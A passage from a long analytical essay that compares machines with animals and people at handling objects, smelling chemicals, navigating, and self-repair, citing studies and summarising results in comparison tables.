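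GPT-6's notes sometimes described sensible plans, such as lifting a towel slightly to check that the hem followed before folding it, but the towel attempt still failed. The model had to specify the position of every finger joint, with no sense of touch and no ready-made grasping skill, so better tools might have improved its score.

Laundry is harder because it joins many such tasks together. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), by the robotics researcher Wai-keung Fung, says that no robot can yet reliably carry a basket to the washing machine, sort the clothes, take them out, hang them up, fold them and iron them. A shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape whenever something touches it. Fung is giving an expert's judgment, not a test result.

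Washing, however, is one part of the laundry where design wins easily. A washing machine takes far less human effort than scrubbing, and it tumbles the clothes in water instead of handling them as a person would. Engineers often succeed by changing the job so that it needs no hands. The washing machine's win would go on a sheet for cleaning clothes, not on the sheet for handling objects, which records the loading and folding that people still do.

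### The wins that people usually quote

Machines outperform animals where the objects are always the same and in the same place. A bottling line fills tens of thousands of bottles an hour. Large industrial arms lift more than two tonnes, compared with a few hundred kilograms for an elephant's trunk. Boston Dynamics advertises that Atlas can lift 30 kilograms repeatedly in temperatures from −20°C to 40°C.

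Whether a robot hand is more precise than a human hand depends on the kind of precision. One hydraulic research hand in Pei's survey returns to the same position to within 0.03 millimeters, while even a surgeon's hand trembles by about 0.1 millimeters. But returning to a known position is easier than finding an object that someone has moved. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained by demonstration work to within 1 to 3 centimeters, which is hundreds of times less precise than the hydraulic hand.

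People quote speed, strength and repeatability because each can appear as one number on a data sheet, whatever the object, but no single number describes how well a robot copes with an unfamiliar kitchen. The robots working in factories are also a selected sample, because companies install robots for the jobs that suit them and leave the rest to people. Some companies also change the job. Brooks points out that soft shipping packages and the suction cups that pick them up have developed together, so the packages now help the robot. The number of parcels handled per hour depends partly on that help.

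### The completed sheet

The table gives the leader on each measure for picking up, using and putting down objects. The last column relies mainly on HandsOn for success and time, so it compares policies with people steering the same simulated hands. People using their own hands would probably be faster still.

| Entry | Prepared workplace | Home or other unprepared place |
|---|---|---|
| Best organism | People; for weight, the elephant | People |
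| Best machine | Industrial arms and production lines | Trained policies with jointed hands |
| Weight lifted | Machines (about 8) | No data |
| Precision | Machines (about 3) | People |
| Time per task | Machines | People; at most 15% of policies' attempts succeeded within the operators' usual time |
| Energy per task | No data | No data |
| Success on practiced tasks | No data | People; best policy 29% |
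| Success on unfamiliar tasks | Does not apply | People; best model 1.9% |
| Grasps before something breaks | No data for simple grippers | People; best claim for a jointed robot hand is 300,000 |
| How the gap is moving | Machines have led for decades | Hands are improving quickly; no earlier scores on the same tasks |

The hardware is changing fastest. In October 2025, Atlas's hand had three fingers and seven degrees of freedom, and Rodriguez told Popular Science, in *Robot hands are becoming more human*, that it could grasp almost anything. A year later the hand had 13 degrees of freedom and could use tools and still lift as much. Pei reports that a hand with 22 degrees of freedom now costs about $6,500, compared with more than $100,000 for the older Shadow hand. Pei also reports that analysts expect sales of robot hands to rise from about 19,000 in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026.

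Progress in control is harder to measure, because nobody ran the HandsOn tasks in earlier years. More examples help with some of the tasks. When Luo and colleagues raised the number of examples from 10 to 438, one policy's success rate at putting a ball in a bowl rose from 7% to 83%. With a similar increase in examples, its success rate at cutting with scissors rose from 1% to 44%. But the policies almost always failed the tasks that require a precise fit, even though those tasks had more examples than most, typically 413 each.

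Stacking blocks is one of those tasks, and one of the oldest in robotics. Brooks recounts that Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks by 1961. In HandsOn, the policies built a four-layer stack 164 times and then lost it in 134 of those cases.

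## Adding the missing cases: smell

AI Impacts included detecting chemicals in air in its list of 32 functions, but neither Yudkowsky's 2007 list nor the MIRI page compares machines with animals at this task. It qualifies under AI Impacts' rule because animals need it to find food and mates, and police forces and armies have for decades wanted machines that can do it. Like handling objects, it is a hand-picked case.

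The function is to detect and identify chemicals in air. The measures are the lowest detectable concentration, speed, false alerts, weight, power use, working hours, and how well the detector names a substance, picks out a target among other smells and follows a smell to its source. Each measure needs one result for a sample brought to the detector and another for a source hidden in a building or a field.

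### How a nose works

Smelling begins when a molecule binds to a receptor, a protein on a nerve cell in the nose. Each of these cells carries only one type of receptor. According to the review *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, each odor molecule binds to several types of receptor, and each type binds several molecules, some more tightly than others. A smell therefore produces a pattern of activity across the receptors, and the brain learns to recognize that pattern. People have about 400 types of receptor. Dogs have roughly 800 to 1,000, according to *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, a 2026 review.

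This arrangement lets a few types of receptor distinguish many smells. If each type could only be on or off, 40 types would give about a trillion patterns. *Odor coding in the mammalian olfactory epithelium* explains that a higher concentration of the same molecule activates a different set of receptors. Nobody knows how many smells people can tell apart. One team estimated at least 1.72 trillion, and critics replied that this was an upper limit.

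### How machines do it

Laboratories usually combine two instruments. A gas chromatograph pushes the sample through a long coated tube, where substances that cling to the coating travel more slowly, so the ingredients of a mixture come out one after another. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge and sorts them by mass and charge, which usually identifies them.

Airport security more often uses ion mobility spectrometry. It also charges the molecules, but it sorts them by how fast they drift through a gas in an electric field. The device needs no vacuum and can fit in one hand, although different substances sometimes drift at the same speed.

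An electronic nose works more like an animal's, with an array of sensors that each respond to many substances and software that learns the resulting patterns. According to *Sniffing Like a Wine Taster*, electronic noses can outdo the human nose in sensitivity and in detecting toxic gases, but they struggle with complex smells and with remembering many of them.

### The lowest detectable concentration

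The most sensitive instruments are mass spectrometers that sample the air directly. Chemists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built one that detects fentanyl, cocaine and several explosives at 10 parts per quadrillion, or one molecule in 100 trillion. The laboratory's *Chemists Develop Contactless System to Detect Fentanyl, Other Drugs* (2025) attributes this sensitivity to a tube that gives the few target molecules seconds, instead of milliseconds, to pick up a charge.

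Measuring dogs' detection limits is harder. In *Canine Olfactory Thresholds to Amyl Acetate in a Biomedical Detection Scenario*, Concha, Guest and colleagues (2019) trained ten dogs for 30 weeks to find amyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas. Each dog sniffed eight pots on a carousel. One held amyl acetate in mineral oil and the others held only oil. The dog sat down when it found the amyl acetate. The handler watched through a one-way mirror without knowing which pot held it.

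Concha and colleagues report thresholds from 40 parts per billion for the least sensitive dog to 1.5 parts per trillion for the most sensitive. These figures do not fit the dilutions listed in the paper. The weakest dilution was one part in 1.5 billion, or about 670 parts per trillion, which is more than 400 times the lower threshold. That threshold may refer to the air above the liquid, but then the two ends of the range use different units. Going by the dilutions, the best dogs were about 40 times as sensitive as the worst, rather than the 27,000 times implied by the reported thresholds.

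The test was also lenient. Concha and colleagues set the threshold at the concentration where a dog would pick the right pot one time in eight, the same rate as guessing. They report that the dogs were 82–96% accurate at the lowest concentrations, but a dog that never sat down would score 87.5% by correctly ignoring seven pots out of eight. Seven of the ten dogs scored no higher than that.

Earlier estimates of the lowest concentration of the same chemical that dogs can smell differ by a factor of almost a million. Two dogs trained with rewards in a natural search detected 1.14 and 1.9 parts per trillion. Six beagles in a laboratory had limits between 52 and 32,600 parts per trillion, and recordings of brain activity in another six showed a response only at a million.

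How well dogs detect explosives also depends on conditions and training. In *Environmental effects on explosive detection threshold of domestic dogs*, Fernandez, Kane and colleagues (2024) tested eight dogs on four explosives in a climate chamber. The dogs were most sensitive to every explosive at 21°C and moderate humidity, and they had trouble with TNT in all conditions. But dogs can learn to detect TNT well. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a 2026 study in a controlled chamber, dogs found TNT in 98% of trials, and in at least 99% when researchers added fumes to mask it.

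The best laboratory instrument is therefore about 100 times as sensitive as the best dog on record, although the chemicals differ. Portable instruments are closer to the dog's 1.14 parts per trillion. PNNL gives 6 parts per trillion for a version that weighs less than 40 pounds, while *Field-Portable Vapor and Trace Residue Detection of Drugs and Explosives* (Ewing, Denis and colleagues) estimates less than 0.1 for one with a 45-pound spectrometer.

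### Speed, mixtures and finding the source

Standard metal-oxide sensors, used in many electronic noses, take minutes to respond. In *High-speed odour sensing using miniaturised electronic nose*, Dennler, Drix and colleagues (2024) describe an electronic nose that identifies puffs of odour lasting tens of milliseconds and follows two odours that alternate up to 60 times a second. They tested it on the kind of apparatus others use for mice and say it matches the time resolution of animal smell. Mass spectrometers have also become fast. One at MIT Lincoln Laboratory detects explosives in less than a second, according to MIT News' *New mass spectrometer will help develop better training for bomb-sniffing dogs*.

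Machines are better than dogs at identifying what they detect. A mass spectrometer can show which drug is present, while a dog only signals that it has found something. Robert Ewing, who led the work at PNNL, told Wetzel (2025), in *Improving Drug Detection Techniques*, that nobody really knows what a dog smells. This can matter in practice. The review *Canine Olfaction* describes a group of dogs trained on pure potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some homemade bombs, and 87% of them missed at least one mixture containing it. The same review still rates dogs above specialized devices at finding a target while ignoring other smells.

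Dogs are also better at following a smell to its source. Wind tears a smell into thin threads with clean air between them, so an animal downwind gets a series of brief whiffs and has to keep moving and sniffing. A male moth weighing about a gram follows such a trail to a female. The Lincoln Laboratory instrument can detect the threads at a distance, but it is the size of a copy machine and someone has to move it. PNNL's *Sniff Test for Explosives Detection Extends Its Reach* (2024) describes a handheld sampler that collects vapor from two to eight feet away in 5 to 10 seconds, but a person has to decide where to point it.

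### Dogs against equipment in Afghanistan

The US military compared dogs with equipment for finding roadside bombs. *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (Pellerin 2010), an official report, covers a briefing by Michael Oates, the general in charge of the Pentagon's office for countering these bombs. The United States had spent nearly $9.5 billion on detecting them since fiscal 2006, but troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had found only about half of them since 2004. Foot patrols with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog did best, sometimes finding as many as 80%.

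These figures do not measure how much the dogs contributed, because the 80% is a peak and the 50% an average. The patrol also included a partner who knew the area and soldiers looking for disturbed ground. The steady 50% does not prove that the detectors were useless either, because bomb-makers kept changing their designs.

Less than two years later, the same office reversed its position. Its spokesman Rod Korba told The Washington Times (2012) that handheld sensors and similar devices had been more successful and that the office was giving dogs less emphasis, though he gave no figures. He blamed the way soldiers used the dogs, saying that troops made friends with them, which made them less effective, and that the military had no good procedure for teaching soldiers to work with them. Dogs remained effective at finding homemade explosives.

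Much of the equipment consisted of drones, ground-penetrating radar, robots and rollers, which find bombs without smelling them, so the reversal does not show that machines had become better than dogs at smelling. As with the washing machine, any win belongs on a separate sheet, in this case one for finding bombs.

### False alerts and handlers' beliefs

The best-known evidence against dogs comes from *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, a study by Lisa Lit and two colleagues. They took 18 certified police dogs and their handlers to a church. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain drugs or explosives, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of them. UC Davis (2011) explains that the researchers chose a church because it was unlikely ever to have held either. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, but the handlers reported 225 alerts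 in 144 searches. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, including the places where the researchers had hidden sausages and tennis balls.

Lit and her colleagues counted an alert whenever the handler reported one. The dogs may have responded to the handlers' unconscious cues, or the handlers may have thought they saw alerts that did not happen. The researchers also deceived the handlers, which does not happen in most real searches.

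DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, avoided the deception. Twenty professional teams searched three rooms, two of which held a target. Half the handlers knew there were two targets, and the rest did not know the number. The teams found the target 50% of the time in the first room and 65% in the second, and 40% of them called an alert in the empty room. Error rates were high in both groups, and knowing the number made no significant difference to false alerts, so handlers' expectations may matter less than the church study suggests.

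Police records show a similar problem. *Bad smell for drug-detection dogs at music festivals* (Lock and Bodkin) reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, carried out more than 94,000 searches after drug dogs signalled between 2013 and June 2023, and found nothing in nearly 71,000. The dogs did better in strip searches. Redfern Legal Centre (2025) puts the success rate at 40% from 2014 to 2023, and the figures in NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026) work out to 61% in 2024 and 62% in 2025. Police were carrying out far fewer searches by then, so they may have become more selective.

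A dog with a good nose can still have a low success rate on the street. Suppose 5 of every 100 people at a festival carry drugs, and a dog signals at 80% of them and at 10% of everyone else. It will signal at 4 carriers and 9 or 10 others, so only 30% of the searches will find drugs. In a test where half the samples contain drugs, 89% of the same dog's signals would be correct. Some of the people found with no drugs may also have handled them earlier in the day. When the Lincoln Laboratory team tested seven working dogs, its instrument found traces of explosive on some of the objects the dogs had "wrongly" picked out. The police figures also omit the dogs' misses, because officers have little reason to search people the dogs ignored, so the people searched are a selected sample, like Wald's returning planes.

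### The completed sheet

The table treats a dog and its handler as one unit, because nobody can separate their errors, and does the same for an instrument and its operator. Like the comparison of running animals' parts with robots' parts, the table favors machines by using the best machine for each measure. No single device combines the speed of the electronic nose with the sensitivity of the laboratory spectrometer.

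| Entry | Sample brought to the detector | Hidden source |
|---|---|---|
| Best organism | Dog | Dog |
| Best machine | Laboratory mass spectrometer | Portable mass spectrometer |
| Lowest concentration | Machines (about 100, on different chemicals) | Level |
| Naming the substance | Machines | Machines |
| Target among other smells | No direct comparison | Dogs, in reviewers' judgement |
| Speed | Level, at about a second | Dogs; about two minutes for a classroom |
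| Following a smell to its source | Does not apply | Dogs |
| Weight | Dogs (about 10) | Level, at about 20 kilograms, but the dog also carries itself |
| Power | No data | No data |
| False alerts | No direct comparison | No data for machines; dog teams 40% in an empty room |
| Hours of work per day | Machines | Machines, if someone is there to operate them |
| How the gap is moving | Machines have improved quickly | PNNL's system shrank from about 435 pounds to a portable size |

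### Predicting a smell from a molecule

Detecting a molecule does not reveal what it smells like to a person. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict a molecule's smell from its structure, represented as a graph of atoms and bonds. They used about 5,000 molecules that perfumers' databases label with words such as "creamy" or "grassy".

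For the test, at least 15 trained people smelled 400 molecules that were new to the model and rated them on 55 words. Lee and colleagues removed samples that were too weak, contaminated or otherwise unsuitable, which left 323. The model, which had only the molecules' structures, came closer to the panel's average than the median panelist did for 53% of them, compared with 41% for an older method.

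This roughly matches the performance of one typical person, not of the panel as a whole. The model did best on words such as "garlic" and "fishy", which go with particular chemical features, and worst on "musk", which covers at least five unrelated kinds of molecule. Lee and colleagues analyzed 50 of the samples and found that in 15 a contaminant, not the named molecule, caused the smell.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks* that results on the standard benchmark have stagnated because of a shortage of data. They adapted a much larger chemical model that includes the three-dimensional shape of molecules. It scored 0.899 and Lee's model scored 0.894, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The score is the chance that a model ranks a molecule with a given smell above one without it.

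Models of smell still do poorly on mirror-image molecules, some pairs of which smell alike while others do not. Lee's type of model cannot tell the two molecules in a pair apart, because its input includes only which atoms connect to which. Han and colleagues' model can, but when the two smells differed it matched the word to the right molecule in only 19 of 34 cases, and guessing would give 17.

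*SCENT* (2026) describes a model that learns from both molecular structures and mass spectra, and afterwards needs only the spectrum to predict a smell. A machine could then describe the smell of a sample without anyone first identifying the molecule in it.

### Why the lists leave smell out

Low commercial demand may be part of the reason. Almost every phone has a camera and a microphone, but hardly any has a chemical sensor, so engineers have had fewer customers for chemical sensors and less practice building them. Demand cannot be the main reason, though, because armies and border police have long wanted better detectors. They also had dogs, which reduced the pressure to build a machine that does the whole job.

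The lack of a theory of smell explains more. Color depends on the wavelength of light and pitch on the frequency of sound, but no such number corresponds to a smell. *Hierarchies of smell* (2026) shows that adding a single methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, can leave a molecule's smell unchanged or remove it. AI Impacts lists detecting, recording and producing for both light and sound, but only detecting for chemicals in air. Writers can cite a striking ratio between transistors and neurons, but they have no equivalent for how well something detects smells.

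The gap in theory may be closing. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026) reports that maps of smell built by different methods share a few underlying dimensions. In *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, a map of the kind Lee and colleagues made also helped to predict how mosquitoes, mice and other species respond to odours. But a mass spectrometer can find TNT without a theory of smell, so the gap in theory does not explain why machines trail dogs in a building or a field.

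The difficulty of the task explains that better. Many explosives and drugs release very few molecules, which arrive in brief whiffs mixed with the smells of perfume, fuel and food. A detector has to catch the molecules, recognize them and move toward their source, and engineers have mostly solved these problems in separate devices.

Selection on the outcome explains the omission of smell less well than that of handling objects. A spectrometer that detects one molecule in 100 trillion belongs on a list of design's wins as much as an aircraft does. The lists omit this win as well as the losses, probably because their writers were not thinking about smell.

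## Adding the missing cases: finding the way

Navigation, like handling objects and smelling, is a hand-picked case missing from both Yudkowsky's list and the MIRI page. Animals need it to reach food and nests, and sailors, pilots and armies have paid for better instruments for centuries.

Finding the way means reaching a particular place that is out of sight at the start. The measures are range, error in position, choice of destination, share of trips that succeed, time to prepare in a new place, and the size and power use of the equipment. Because the result depends on what counts as part of the navigation system, the sheet at the end has separate columns for navigation with satellites, without satellites, and without satellites using equipment an insect could carry.

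### Birds that cross oceans

In October 2022 a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping. According to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*, it covered about 13,560 kilometers in 11 days and one hour, which works out at 51 kilometers an hour. USGS's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record* gives the bird's age as four months, so it had never made the journey before.

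The flight is strong evidence of endurance but weaker evidence of accuracy. Field & Stream's *Juvenile Bird Sets a World Record with Nonstop 8,435-Mile Flight* reports that the bird flew over Kiribati and Vanuatu, then turned sharply right for Tasmania, where it landed a day later. An expert quoted in the article did not know whether it had got lost. Audubon's *These Mighty Shorebirds Keep Breaking Flight Records* reports that an earlier record holder, an adult male, landed in New South Wales after more than 8,100 miles, though observers expected it to finish in New Zealand. A record for the longest nonstop flight favors birds that miss their destination, because a detour adds distance. Estimating godwits' accuracy would take data on every tagged bird, including those that disappeared at sea.

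Pigeons allow a better test because their owners know where the birds should go. They can return to their lofts from places hundreds of kilometers away that they have never visited, but owners can measure the final error only for birds that arrive. Lost pigeons are left out of the record, like the bombers missing from Wald's data.

### Compasses and maps

To get home from an unfamiliar place, an animal needs something like a map to know which way home is and a compass to keep to that direction. Biologists understand the compasses better than the maps.

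Pigeons use the sun to find their way, correcting for the time of day because the sun moves across the sky by about 15° an hour. When experimenters used artificial light to shift pigeons' body clocks by six hours, the birds flew off about 90° from the right direction on sunny days. Songbirds that migrate at night can use the stars. In planetarium experiments, young birds learned which point the sky turned around and treated it as north.

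Birds can also sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, but nobody has shown conclusively how. One proposal is that the field affects chemical reactions in light-sensitive proteins in the eye. Another is that crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral, turn inside cells like compass needles. Iron-rich cells in pigeons' beaks seemed to support the magnetite proposal until 2012, when researchers identified them as immune cells.

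Biologists also disagree about how pigeons work out where they are. Pigeons that cannot smell often fail to get home from unfamiliar places, so some biologists think the birds learn which smells the wind brings from which direction. Others think pigeons use the magnetic field to find their position, or that losing their sense of smell disturbs them in other ways. Biologists agree more about what happens near home, where pigeons recognize landmarks and often follow roads.

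### Path integration

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* can find their way home without a map by keeping a running total of their own movements, a method biologists call path integration. The ant needs to remember only the current total, not its route. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 meters east, then 40 meters north. Home is now 30 meters west and 40 meters south, 50 meters away in a straight line. If the ant then walks 18 meters west, home is 12 meters west and 40 meters south, about 42 meters away.

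Desert ants get direction from light in the sky, the magnetic field and the wind, and distance by counting steps and watching the ground move past (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, 2024). If an experimenter carries an ant from a food site to its nest entrance, it runs away from the nest, in the direction that would have led home from the food. The ant's running total of direction and distance resets only when it goes inside.

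Direction errors add up differently depending on the compass. The table gives the sideways error of a traveler who walks straight ahead in 10-meter legs and measures distance perfectly.

| How the traveler judges direction | Error after 100 m | Error after 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| No compass; adds up turns, misjudging each by 1° the same way | 9.6 m | 36 m |
| Compass that is always 5° off the same way | 8.7 m | 17 m |
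| Compass that is 5° off to a random side on each leg | about 2.8 m | about 3.9 m |

Without a compass, doubling the distance nearly quadruples the error, because each misjudged turn affects every later leg. With random compass errors, doubling the distance adds only about 40%, because many of the errors cancel out, so even a poor compass is very useful. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple model to data from desert ants. The best match had a random heading error of 57°, which did not accumulate.

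Ants also make errors when they look for their nest. Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf (2020), in *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant*, let 166 ants of two species walk 10 meters along a channel to food, then moved them to a parallel channel that had no nest. On average, the ants searched 10.25 meters along it, an error of 2.5%. Individual errors were larger, but they partly cancel in the average because some ants stopped too early and others too late. The reported variances imply a typical error of about 1.6 meters for salt-pan ants and 3.2 meters for silver ants, or 16% and 32% of the distance.

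An ant that is a meter or two off still has to find a tiny hole in the ground, so it needs backup methods. It searches in loops around where the nest should be and compares what it sees with remembered views. It then follows the plume of carbon dioxide rising from the entrance, according to *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*. *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* reports that ants on flat salt pans, where there is little else to see, build taller hills over their nests to serve as landmarks.

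Biologists disagree about whether insects also have a "cognitive map", a single mental picture of their surroundings. Many have treated taking a new shortcut between two known places as proof of one. Voegeli and colleagues trained 60 ants to visit two feeders along separate channels, whose walls hid every landmark. They then removed the first feeder and opened a channel that led past the second. Two thirds of the ants made their first turn on the second feeder's side, whereas ants that knew only one feeder split eight to nine. Path integration alone can therefore produce shortcuts, so they are weak evidence for a map.

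### Satellites and drifting instruments

A satellite receiver calculates its position from how long radio signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver works out the distance from the delay. It needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to correct its own clock. A phone under open sky is usually accurate to within about five meters, and a surveyor's receiver to within a few centimeters. The error does not grow with the distance traveled.

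An insect's navigation errors do grow as it travels. Ou and colleagues cite a study that tracked honeybees on their first trip to a food site 2,300 meters from the hive, which they had learned about from other bees' dances. The bees most often began searching about 200 meters from the site, so a phone would be about 40 times as accurate at that distance. Some of the bees' error may come from the dance rather than their navigation.

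Satellite signals do not reach underwater, and an enemy can jam or fake them. The usual backup is inertial navigation, which is path integration with better instruments. It adds up measured acceleration and rotation to estimate position. Everitt, White and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying*, tested such a system on a ship off Australia. After six hours and 83 kilometers, its position estimate was 26 kilometers off, and its plotted course crossed onto land.

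Inertial errors depend on time more than on distance, which favors fast vehicles. Airliners crossed oceans with inertial systems for decades before they had satellite navigation, and their errors grew by up to about two kilometers an hour. At that rate, a godwit would be around 500 kilometers off after 265 hours, enough to miss Tasmania. If godwits usually reach the right coast, they must correct their course on the way.

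### Magnetic and gravity maps

The Earth's magnetic field varies slightly from place to place because of the rocks below, so an aircraft with a good sensor and a map of these variations can correct its inertial navigation system. They are small, typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometers in a field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla, and the aircraft's own magnetism can be hundreds of times larger than these variations. Q-CTRL, an Australian company, developed a sensor that measures the field through its effect on rubidium atoms, and software that learns the aircraft's magnetism during the flight.

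*Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the company's trials. At the end of a 365-kilometer flight, the inertial system was off by 19.3 kilometers and the magnetic system by 515 meters. The magnetic system's best result was an error of 22 meters, but on that flight both systems also received the plane's velocity in three dimensions, and the inertial system was off by only 319 meters. Muradoğlu and colleagues write that a system working without satellites would have only an airspeed sensor, so 515 meters is the fairer figure.

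The ship Everitt and colleagues used carried another Q-CTRL instrument, which measures gravity by tracking falling atoms with laser pulses. Matching its readings to a gravity map cut the final position error from 26 kilometers to about 4. For the first 70 kilometers, the error stayed at around one nautical mile (1.85 kilometers). The result comes from a single stretch of one voyage, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

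Both methods need an existing map. The ship navigated without satellite signals, but its gravity map came from satellite measurements of the sea. Public global magnetic maps show details only down to about three kilometers and cover the oceans poorly, so the godwit's route over the Pacific would be a hard test. The young godwit may have had something like a stored map, since a bird on its first migration probably relies partly on an inherited direction.

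### Small drones that copy insects

Robots often navigate by camera, building a detailed map as they move. When Ou and colleagues ran a popular program of this kind in an indoor hall, the map took up about 600 megabytes and the program kept two processors of a desktop computer busy, which is too much for a small drone.

van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*, used an insect's strategy on a drone that weighs 56 grams and has 192 kilobytes of working memory. On the way out, it stores a panoramic picture every meter or two, compressed to 16 bytes. On the way back, it uses path integration to get near the place where it took the next picture, then moves until its view matches. This cancels the error before it can build up.

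The drone stored a 56-meter route in 0.65 kilobytes, and followed routes of up to about 100 meters before its battery ran low. After five meters of path integration, its sideways error was typically 13 centimeters, equivalent to a heading error of about 1.5°. In a separate test, it returned to within about half a meter of where a stored picture was taken in eight of nine attempts. Unlike an ant, which can take a straight line home, the drone has to retrace its outward route.

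Bee-Nav, which Ou and colleagues tested on a larger drone, lets the drone fly straight home. The drone first makes a short flight around its home, as honeybees do. A small neural network learns to turn each panoramic picture into an arrow pointing home, using path integration to provide the correct answers for training. The drone can then fly out by any route, return by path integration and use the network to correct the remaining error.

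The drone came within half a meter of home on every flight of 30 to 110 meters, using a 3.4-kilobyte network. On flights of 200 to 600 meters, using a 42-kilobyte network, it succeeded 70% of the time, or 50% in strong wind. These percentages are rough because each setting had only four or five flights. The team also helped the drone by placing objects on the ground as landmarks in the largest field, and by ending each test once the drone was close enough to home, because it could not recognize its home.

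Ou and colleagues also compared the path integration of robots and insects in the same simulated task. Each simulated traveler searched for three minutes and then flew straight back. They measured the area around home that contained 99% of the end points, as a share of the whole flight area, so lower is better.

| Traveler | Share of the flight area |
|---|---|
| Drone with a magnetic compass (another team's) | 0.24% |
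| Honeybee | 3.4% |
| Bee-Nav drone, without a compass | 3.84% |
| Desert ant | 7.6% |

Ou and colleagues call their model a coarse approximation, and the honeybee's figure again includes any errors in the dance. Still, a good drone seems to be at least as accurate as an insect at path integration, so the insects' main advantage is that they need so little equipment. A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram and navigates over several kilometers. The 56-gram drone is more than 500 times as heavy, and van Dijk and colleagues described it in 2024 as the lightest robot to navigate by vision. They also cite a chip that does path integration from a camera on 2.4 milliwatts, but the chip is only one part of a navigation system.

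### The completed sheet

A writer could make design appear to win by showing only the first column, or nature by showing only the last. Insects lead the last column mostly because no machine light enough to compete has done the whole job.

| Entry | Satellites allowed | No satellites, any size | No satellites, insect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best organism | Godwit for range, honeybee for measured error | The same | Honeybee, desert ant |
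| Best machine | Satellite receiver | Aircraft with inertial and magnetic navigation | None; the nearest is a 56-gram drone |
| Range | Level; both cross oceans | Level; both cross oceans | Insects; several kilometers, against 100 meters for the drone |
| Error in position | Machines (about 40, against honeybees) | Machines, as a share of distance (more than 10, against honeybees); no data for birds | No machine light enough |
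| Choice of destination | Machines; anywhere outdoors | Machines; anywhere on a good map | Insects; home and known food sites |
| Trips that succeed | No data for animals | No data | No data for insects; Bee-Nav 70–100%, with a heavier drone |
| Time to prepare in a new place | Machines; about a minute | Animals; the aircraft needs a survey first | No machine light enough |
| Size and power use | Level with birds, leaving out the satellites | Birds; the magnetic system fills about 4 liters | Insects |
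| How the gap is moving | Machines have led for decades | Machines are improving quickly | Drones need far less memory than before, but are still hundreds of times too heavy |

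## Adding the missing cases: self-repair, growth and self-copying

Organisms heal their own cuts, grow from a single cell or a small fragment, and make copies of themselves. Machines mostly do none of these things. The self-replicating butterfly was Yudkowsky's only example of biology's lead in 2007. These cases are also hand-picked, and they are more one-sided than smell or navigation because anyone could guess the winner without looking up any figures.

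The measures are how much the system restores or makes, how fast, how many times and how reliably it does so, and what it needs from outside. The system is at first a single organism or machine, which may take in energy and raw materials. Finished parts and human helpers count as outside help.

### Repair in living bodies

Radiation and chemical reactions damage tens of thousands of DNA letters in each human cell every day. The two strands of DNA carry the same information, so enzymes can cut out a damaged letter and use the opposite strand to restore it. Other enzymes check new DNA as the cell copies it. These checks and the copying enzyme's own accuracy keep errors to roughly one letter in a billion or fewer, a handful per division in a cell with 6.2 billion letters.

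Machines are better than cells at correcting errors in stored information. A hard disk stores extra bits from which it can recalculate lost ones, and manufacturers typically promise at most one unreadable bit per 100 trillion read. Reading a disk and copying a genome are slightly different jobs, but the disk's error rate is at least 10,000 times lower.

Organisms are better than human designs at repairing themselves. *Self-Healing Polymers and Composites* (Blaiszik, Kramer and colleagues, 2010) divides wound healing into three stages. Blood clots and the wound becomes inflamed immediately, cells multiply and lay down new tissue over several days, and the body then remodels that tissue for months. A skin scar reaches about 80% of the original skin's strength. Broken bone usually regains its full strength without a scar, although in a few percent of fractures the ends never join.

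Some animals can regrow whole body parts. A young axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a lost leg in about two months, though repeated amputations at the same place make regrowth much less likely to succeed. Biologists removed the eye lens from the same newts 18 times over 16 years, and the last lens was as good as the first. A planarian, a small flatworm, can regrow its whole body from less than a hundredth of it. These are extreme examples, and people cannot regrow a lost leg.

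### Plastics that heal

In 2001, a team at the University of Illinois made a plastic that repaired its own cracks. It contained tiny capsules of liquid and grains of a catalyst. A crack broke the capsules, and the liquid ran into the gap, where the catalyst hardened it. The plastic recovered up to 75% of its toughness, or resistance to cracking.

Each capsule works only once. Later materials pumped the liquid through networks of channels, like blood vessels. Blaiszik and colleagues report that these networks raised the number of repairs at one spot to seven, then 16, then more than 30.

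The current record is 1,000 repair cycles. Turicek, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Self-healing for the long haul*, printed strips of a meltable plastic between the layers of a glass-fiber composite, a type of material used in aircraft and wind turbines. A machine pulled the layers apart until a crack was 50 millimeters long, then closed it. Built-in heaters warmed the sample to 130°C for 15 minutes, melting the strips, which stuck the layers back together. Each cycle took about an hour, including cooling.

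The result depends on the baseline. Turicek and colleagues mostly compare the healed material with a plain composite without strips, which is about a third as tough as their own material when new. The table adds a comparison with their undamaged material, calculated from their figures.

| Repair | Toughness against plain composite | Toughness against the same material when new |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 177% | 57% |
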